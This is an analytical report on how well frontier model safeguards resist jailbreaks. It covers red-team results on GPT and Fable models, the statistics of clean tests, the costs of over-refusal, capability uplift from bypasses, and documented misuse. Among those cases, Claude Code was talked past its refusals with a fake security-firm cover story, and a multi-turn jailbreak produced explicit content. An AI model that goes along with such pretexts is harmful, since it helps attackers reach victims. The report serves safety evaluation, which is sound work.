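Cybersecurity safeguards have held up less well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), in April AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testers, though AISI's jailbreak was the one that most needed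 retesting.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily before its July release. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which is about 80 years on a single A100 chip. Four private organisations also attacked the model over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI nonetheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without reducing the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

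These results show that 700,000 GPU-hours of searching by OpenAI missed attacks that a skilled outside team could find in about an afternoon. GPT-5.6 may still have been harder to attack than GPT-5.5, because AISI had unusually detailed access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards and probably benefited from its experience breaking an earlier OpenAI system.

### What testers found on Fable 5

Accounts of Fable 5 seem to conflict, but the system card, which includes AISI's own statement and other testers' results, largely resolves the disagreement. CNAS wrote that AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer work within days. Anthropic has emphasised that its testing found no universal jailbreak.

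| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks; some multi-step work, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
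| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
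| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

AISI's first jailbreak was broad, getting answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. AISI was still improving the method when Fable 5 launched.

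Both accounts are therefore accurate but incomplete. CNAS leaves out that the longer attacks worked only some of the time. Anthropic's claim depends on its definition of a universal jailbreak, which must unblock most or all cyber tasks, and the tasks in its tests required carrying out an attack from start to finish. AISI did not call its jailbreak universal, though the jailbreak might well have qualified under a looser definition that counted answers to questions.

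Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did about that well against complete attacks, at least in the time AISI had, but lasted a few hours against single questions. The unnamed partner's clean result doesn't contradict this, because the partner tried jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI developed its own.

The bug bounty figures also need careful reading. Most of the effort targeted Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a separately trained version of the probe that screens traffic first. Anthropic also estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts, which works out to one attempt every 36 seconds. Many were probably quick tries, whereas Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a single attack.

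AISI warned against using these times to judge whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 had better safeguards, because it had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went.

### Newer models

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, look somewhat better. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it, sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, but in each one a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan sent the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

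The definition of success had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, so getting the model to find one no longer counts as bypassing a safeguard. In one of the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported, the model had found and patched a flaw, and Anthropic did not count it for that reason.

Franco's automated tests were less favourable to Fable 5.1. Across ten categories of harm, the attacks that Franco used on all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Results also varied greatly by subject. Almost no attacks on either Fable model succeeded for exploit development and ransomware, while persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 45.6% of requests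 involving psychological manipulation. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the two models are about equally robust in cybersecurity. It is also what one would expect from Davies's explanation, since Anthropic built its strongest classifiers for dangers other than psychological manipulation.

OpenAI also reported progress in September, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the work. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI reported that one part of this search used 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models.

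The improvement is probably real. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% without its classifiers, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the set to break earlier models, so those models look worse on it than they would on new attacks, but the set also included prompts from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. However, the card's account of jailbreak testing has no result from AISI, which broke GPT-5.6 in every round and would have been a harder test than the organisations whose findings OpenAI had managed to fix.

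### Why a clean test and a fast bypass are compatible

Suppose testers work for T hours and find no universal jailbreak. Assume that successes arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none is then

e^(−rT)

A clean test becomes less likely as r rises, so the usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

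If red-teamers spend 1,000 hours without a success, the upper bound on their success rate is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. The public can spend far more time than that. If 100 million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them attacks it for ten hours, the total is 10,000 hours. At the upper bound, that would produce 30 successes on average.

The true rate may be much lower, but a fast bypass can still be likely. If the rate were one success every 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test would find nothing about 90% of the time, yet 10,000 hours of public effort would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A developer could run an honest test, find nothing, and still see a universal jailbreak in the first week after release.

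More testing helps, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 hours of public effort would have at most a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a developer would need about 580,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful jailbreak. That is a year of full-time work for about 280 people.

The bound is weaker for most of the actual tests. Anthropic's January study supports a rate of no more than about one success every 570 hours, and Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing on Fable 5.1 support a rate of no more than one every 25 hours. If the 2,000 submissions in Fable 5's private bounty took as long on average as the public attempts, they took about 20 hours in total. Finding nothing in that time is consistent with one success every seven hours.

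Narrow jailbreaks are easier to find. Participants in the public bounty found two in roughly 1,000 hours. At that rate, they would find about 20 in 10,000 hours if Fable 5 behaved like Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, so Anthropic had reason to expect reports of narrow bypasses soon after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered one early public claim, which the company rejected, and Amazon's findings reached US officials within days.

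The calculation also assumes that the public and the testers are equally skilled, have the same access, face the same safeguards and mean the same thing by success. None of these assumptions is quite true. Most members of the public are worse at jailbreaking than professionals and cannot see inside the safeguards, which lowers their success rate, but they can raise it by automating attacks and sharing partial results. Different people may also find the same bypass, so 30 successes could involve far fewer than 30 techniques. And once a developer changes its safeguards, the earlier clean hours were spent testing a different system from the one attackers face.

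The assumption of a constant rate is probably the worst of these. AISI got further with Fable 5 in a few hours than most of the bounty participants did in about 1,000. If a handful of teams can find jailbreaks that nearly everyone else would miss, it matters more whether one of them tried than how many hours the rest put in. A long test in which less skilled people find nothing can then be weak evidence that the safeguards hold. Among the public, too, 10,000 hours of attempts by beginners may be less dangerous than a week of work by one good team.

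### What robustness costs ordinary users

Like Anthropic with its safety margin, OpenAI blocked more requests to make GPT-5.6 Sol harder to jailbreak. It reported that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. That figure doesn't separate attackers from people doing legitimate security work, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder some harmless users. It let those users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks despite the extra blocking.

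Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, show more clearly the tradeoff between blocking dangerous biology requests and allowing harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. This means the share of dangerous requests answered fell by about half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose almost fivefold.

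The practical effect depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose one in 1,000 biology questions is dangerous. Out of 100,000 questions, Astra would refuse about 17 more dangerous ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 3,700 more harmless ones. That tradeoff may be justified if one of the 17 could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would not be if the questions concerned minor software bugs. Real users ask easier questions than those in a test, so the models would probably wrongly refuse fewer of them.

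Astra's standard safeguards block ordinary users from a large part of what the model can do in cybersecurity. Under them, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a sample exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. It completed 92% under the looser safeguards for vetted defenders. Before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for some work unrelated to cybersecurity.

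Heavy blocking can also make a model look more robust than it is. OpenAI noted that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Franco found something similar with Fable 5, which replied to 56.1% of the attack prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the strongest attack worked about equally often, on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. A model should not answer harmful requests, so this blocking still counts as protection. But a test made up only of harmful requests doesn't measure how many honest users also get no reply. A developer that publishes a jailbreak rate should also publish the rate of wrongful refusals.

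Strong safeguards vary in how much legitimate use they block. The weapons classifiers that went 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak flagged very little ordinary traffic, probably because few people have an innocent reason to ask for what the classifiers block. Even in cybersecurity, where much work is dual use, Fable 5.1 interrupted less defensive work than Fable 5 had at launch and held up about as well against Anthropic's automated attacker. Some of that improvement came from deciding to allow more, which any developer can do immediately, and some came from classifiers that distinguished defensive from offensive work more accurately.

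### Using the results to decide on a release

These tests are most reliable for judging a particular change to the safeguards. If the same team repeats the same attack before and after a fix, the difference shows whether the fix stopped it. The drop in the attack's success rate from 10.0% to zero in OpenAI's test is evidence of this kind. It doesn't show how long the fix will last against someone who adapts the attack. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an old method to Fable 5's launch safeguards, which suggests that a fix may last only days against a determined team.

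A rule that required passing every test would have blocked every model AISI had tried to test by December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI checking the final fix, and released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. Those decisions are defensible only if the company assumed that someone would get past the safeguards and had other ways to limit the damage. For a model whose misuse could kill many people, it would be reasonable to demand a successful retest before release, because a few weeks' delay would do little harm by comparison.

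The number of hours gives some idea of which attackers the safeguards will stop. Seven hours of expert work will discourage a bored teenager, but it is a small effort for a criminal group expecting to steal millions and a trivial one for a government. A seven-hour result is therefore more reassuring for a developer worried mainly about casual misuse than for one worried about organised crime.

That reassurance lasts only while the technique stays secret. The time to jailbreak measures how long the first attacker needs, and AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time the next one may need once an attack is public. A developer that releases a model because it tested well also needs a way to learn of new bypasses and fix them before they spread.

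## What an attacker gains from a bypass

To estimate how much capability an attacker gains from a bypass, evaluators give the same tasks to the new model with its safeguards off and to the best tool already available. They turn the safeguards off because refusals would hide what the model can do. The difference between the two scores is roughly the most capability a jailbreak can add.

The jailbreak may also make the model worse at its work. Suppose the model completes a share C of the tasks without safeguards and keeps a fraction k of that ability when jailbroken, while the best alternative completes a share A. The gain is then

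kC − A

Most comparisons assume that k is 1. A gain on test tasks is also only a guide to g, the increase in an attacker's chance of carrying out a real attack.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so tests of Mythos 5 with safeguards off show what an attacker could gain from a complete bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The attacker's obvious alternative is Opus 4.8, which was already on sale and answers when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on several tests.

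| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash a program through a memory flaw, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
| OSS-Fuzz, harder level | Use a flaw to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| ExploitBench | Complete steps towards an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
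| Firefox 147 | Build a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |

A bypass that only gets Fable 5 to reproduce known flaws therefore adds little to what Opus 4.8 offers, while one that lets it build exploits adds a lot. That is why, in the dispute over Fable 5, it mattered whether other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. But the gain from flaw finding is larger when the model has to search without hints. OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, and the share in which Mythos 5 caused a crash was nearly 20 percentage points higher than the share for Opus 4.8.

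The two models fail at different stages. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a full exploit. Anthropic describes similar "cliffs" in its account of ExploitBench, where every language model tested could trigger the known flaws but only models since Opus 4.6 got further. A test that stops at finding the flaw may make a model just below a cliff look nearly as capable as one just above it.

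The 88.4% comes from a test that was easier than taking over a Firefox user's computer. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, which Mozilla fixed in the next version of the browser, and ran the test without the sandbox that normally separates web content from the rest of the machine. A real attacker would need a flaw that users had not yet patched and a way out of the sandbox.

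The single-try success rate also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 24 tries with Opus 4.8 would give about the same chance of at least one working exploit as one try with Mythos 5. They are probably not independent, because some flaws are easier to exploit than others. Still, for a patient attacker who needs only one exploit, part of the gain from a bypass is saved time and money. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but they are much weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short attack tasks despite those safeguards.

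The gain may be larger for people without security skills. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote from the company's own employees, and it doesn't include how many attempts failed. Still, it suggests that the model can supply much of the skill an attacker lacks, which a test comparing two models working alone would not measure.

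### Simulated networks and public rivals

AISI tests whether models can carry out long attacks in simulated networks. In one network, "The Last Ones", the model starts with no passwords and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts in spring 2026 and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

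At the time, anyone could use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to a small group. The result weakened the case that restricting Mythos Preview would keep this level of ability from attackers. But ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally capable. With 2 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

In later tests, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, completed it in 7 of 10. So a public model did about as well as the restricted ones on this network too.

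The restricted models kept a clear lead in exploit building. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on ExploitBench. Anthropic's figures are 69% and 34%, but it used the same set-up for every model, which may not have been the best one for GPT-5.5. In June, AISI also placed Mythos 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 on its expert-level tasks. A company can therefore cite the network attack results to argue that its model adds little, although critics can cite the exploit results in response.

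Publicly available rival models have safeguards too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its scores come from controlled tests and do not necessarily reflect the capabilities ordinary users can access. An attacker who wanted GPT-5.5's full ability also needed a jailbreak for that model, which took AISI six hours to develop. If two rival developers each count the other's jailbroken model as the available alternative, each can call its own bypass harmless. The comparison is fair only if attackers can get past the rival's safeguards, and someone should test that too.

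All these networks were easier targets than a well-run company. AISI put the model inside the network and told it what to reach, and nobody responded to alarms. No model AISI had tested by July completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, although several got to step 21 of 23. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current commercial software and hardware, and the model solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. In one success, it found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let users with read-only access change and delete data. The models can therefore attack real systems, but they are much less capable against hardened targets.

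### How quickly the comparison changes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic also let ordinary Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's launch safeguards had blocked. An attacker then had little reason to jailbreak Fable 5 to find flaws, since Opus 5 would do almost the same work on request.

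The gain from unlocking exploits lasted longer. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on cyber tests, including the Firefox one. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison for each ability that a bypass unlocks whenever a strong public model appears. A single overall rating of the model's capability would not show the change that Opus 5 made.

### The novice biology trial

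Capability gain is harder to measure in biology, where much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

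The participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing samples did not know which group each came from. The AI models ran without active safety classifiers, so the trial reasonably approximates access through a jailbreak that does not reduce the model's capability.

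The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

If 6.6% is the success rate without AI, the upper limit corresponds to a rate of about 17% with AI, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. The earlier worked example assumed only a two-point gain for a serious attack. Laboratory tasks differ from attacks, but the trial is too imprecise to rule out a gain of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

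Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand technique better than text.

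This trial compared using AI with using the internet without AI, whereas the cyber tests compared one AI model with another. The trial therefore measures what AI added in total, and jailbreaking one model when others are available would usually add less.

The models are also old. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the later part. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not make most novices competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

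### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic judges biological and chemical risk against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. The novice trial is compatible with this because it tested weaker models and could not rule out a substantial gain. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July, it judged that Opus 5 posed no greater biological or chemical risk than Mythos 5.

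The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a 16-hour exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Each team paired an AI expert with a biologist, who was a plant-disease specialist in three teams and a generalist in the other three. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been.

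Other trials found serious weaknesses in Mythos 5. Five teams used it to draw up catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts said the model rarely produced original ideas, gave overconfident estimates and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic expects better tools and prompting to fix some of the model's faults, such as invented citations. The company also thinks the model could already speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel weapon and improve their chances of success.

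Different companies' leading models are close when compared on knowledge alone. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a test of practical virology questions on which human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbroken Fable 5 would therefore give almost no extra help on such questions to someone who had already jailbroken GPT-5.6, but it could greatly help someone who had jailbroken neither. In biology, where the leading companies all try to block this material, the first reliable bypass of any leading model may matter more than the next few.

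### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, for example because the model has to follow complicated instructions while solving the problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss as the share of the model's normal accuracy that a jailbreak removes. This share, the jailbreak tax, is 1 − k in the formula above.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested how accurately models answer after a jailbreak. Because the quality of weapons instructions is hard to grade, it used models made to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92% in mathematics, even though both kinds were good at getting an answer. A test that counts any answer as a successful jailbreak would greatly overstate how useful some attacks are.

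The models in that study were versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the loss has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when given the most time to think. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got past Anthropic's classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, so the 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak in the company's January study are less reassuring than they looked.

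AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 likewise appeared to preserve the model's abilities, as did the best one that OpenAI found. An attacker can also choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's abilities least, so the average loss across 28 techniques matters less than the smallest loss from one that still gets past the safeguards.

Long tasks may be different. In a preliminary test on a biology task that required the model to act over many steps, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each turn of a long cyber task also makes the results worse, but this argument does not apply to universal jailbreaks such as AISI's.

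Even a modest loss of ability from a jailbreak could erase a small gain. If Mythos 5 lost 7.7% of its ability, its CyberGym score would fall from 83.8% to about 77%, just below Opus 4.8's. Its Firefox score would still be about 82% after the same loss, and a 40% loss would leave it at 53%, six times Opus 4.8's. These figures are only illustrations, because they apply losses from biology tests to cyber tasks. But they suggest that a developer should not count on the jailbreak tax to offset a large gain. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

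### Skilled attackers, newer models and attacks at scale

A trial with novices leaves out the people most able to use a model's help. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, users with more scientific expertise got more out of Mythos 5. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some experts, such as laboratory scientists with little computing experience. A skilled attacker can spot a wrong answer, supply a missing step and ask a better question. Such attackers are far rarer than novices, but they start much closer to success, so a small improvement may be enough.

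Careful human trials are also slow compared with the pace of model development. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later announced that Mythos Preview could build exploits on its own. If a trial of Opus 4.6 had taken as long as the biology trial, its reassuring result would have come after Mythos Preview had become the greater concern. Automated tests are much faster, but they don't measure what people do with the model.

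Most of these tests also measure the chance of success on one task, while a jailbroken model can work on thousands at once. Suppose a criminal group can attack 50 companies a year and succeeds against 10% of them. If a model lets it attack 5,000 with the same success rate, break-ins rise from 5 to 500 a year, although a test of single attacks would show no gain. Small differences in success rate also add up over many targets. Mythos 5's 18.5-point lead on OSS-Fuzz would mean about 1,850 more crashes across 10,000 similar targets, though most would probably not lead to a usable exploit.

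An attacker gains more from using a bypass at scale only if they could not get the same volume of work from another model. Heavy use also makes the attacker easier for the developer to catch.

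## What followed when safeguards failed in deployed models

Records from deployed models show some of what people have actually done, while tests only estimate what an attacker could do with a jailbroken model. Outsiders have bypassed the safeguards on many major models within days of launch, and developers have banned spies, extortionists and weapons engineers for misusing their products. In the best-documented cases of misuse, however, attackers mostly relied on cover stories, stolen access and false identities rather than on prompts published by well-known jailbreakers.

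### Public bypasses soon after launch

Public jailbreaking is about as old as ChatGPT, whose early users shared a prompt called "Do Anything Now". The best-known jailbreaker now is a pseudonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator. Gülen (2025) reports in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* that, for about a year and a half up to August 2025, Pliny had bypassed the safeguards on nearly every major OpenAI model, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, within hours or days of its release. Pliny also publishes jailbreak prompts for various companies' models on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the collection had more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark).

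That month OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and Pliny got past their safeguards within hours. He posted screenshots in which the model appeared to give instructions for making methamphetamine, the nerve agent VX and malware. The screenshots are good evidence that the model answered requests it should have refused, but much weaker evidence of danger, because an outsider can't tell from them whether the instructions would work or add anything to what a search engine finds.

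Before the release, OpenAI tested the models against something worse than a jailbreak. It put them through "worst-case fine-tuning", further training meant to bring out dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its safety advisers concluded that the models stayed below its high-risk thresholds. If they were right, Pliny's bypass made little difference to the risk of the release and mainly embarrassed OpenAI, which had advertised the models' resistance to jailbreaks.

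In July 2026, Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. This claim is harder to assess because nobody without the technique can check how many requests it unlocks or how well a jailbroken model works. Withholding the technique stops other attackers from copying it, but developers can't fix it if they haven't seen it either.

Nearly every model is jailbroken after launch, so a successful jailbreak doesn't help distinguish dangerous releases from harmless ones. A rule restricting access to any model that the jailbreaker Pliny broke would have taken GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 away from the public, though both were far less capable than the models that worry governments today.

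### An older model that stayed on sale

In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 would write sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. According to 鞭牛士Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's tests, the model complied with all ten of the reporters' direct requests. An independent researcher in Britain had also found a way to get such material over several turns of conversation, which worked on two other older models, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. TechCrunch got a similar result with its own scenario, kept its records and had an outside AI safety researcher review the method.

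The newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted the technique, but Anthropic went on selling the three older models. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that the researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty and received only automated replies. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, still counted about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day that August. Dubach (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was still available on November 7 and that Anthropic will retire it no earlier than February 5, 2027.

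Leaving the model on sale is easy to defend on the grounds that it adds little to users' capabilities, because explicit prose is available all over the internet. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) raises a different concern, the protection of minors, which doesn't depend on what attackers could get elsewhere. The episode also shows that a fix in a new model doesn't help people who use the old one, which would matter more if the old model's fault involved something dangerous.

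### Spies posing as a security firm

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and used it to break into organisations. The group tried about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

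The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, much like the hacker in Uren's account. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

Vetted access might well have stopped or at least slowed this group, because a real testing firm can show contracts with the companies whose systems it attacks. A government could set up a front company with real clients, but that takes time and leaves traces.

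The 80 to 90% figure describes how much of the labour Claude did, not how much it added to what the attackers could do. A state-backed group could presumably have carried out the same attacks with more staff. Claude's main contribution may have been to let a few people attack many targets at once.

### Break-ins on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they are not a fair sample of misuse. These are five of the cyber operations:

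| Attackers | Known targets | What the AI did | Known duration | Would checking new customers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security software had detected, sorted stolen data | Not given | Probably, unless the group used a convincing front |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many, including about 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all the work in that breach | About three weeks on one stolen key | Only in part |
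| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws and wrote exploits around the clock | Not given | Probably |
| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 organisations, of which at least 14 let the attacker in | Helped write an exploit and a search engine for stolen personal data | About a month | No, the attacker used stolen keys throughout |
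| Russian-speaking extortionists | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | Scanned for weaknesses and tried to exploit them | About four days | Only in part |

Anthropic traced the accounts used in these operations through its own investigations and banned them, but it seldom explains how it first detected an attacker or how long the operation had been running. For many victims the bans came too late. The hacktivist had already copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political parties' donors and members. One ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk theft in only hours. A ban after the theft may prevent the next attack, but it doesn't count towards d, the share of attackers caught in time.

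Several attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing and makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. Checking the identity of new customers doesn't prevent this. Limiting what each customer may do would help more, because an attacker with an ordinary customer's key would still face the ordinary safeguards. But vetted defenders would be allowed to do more, so their keys would be more valuable to steal. The Russian-speaking extortionists tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

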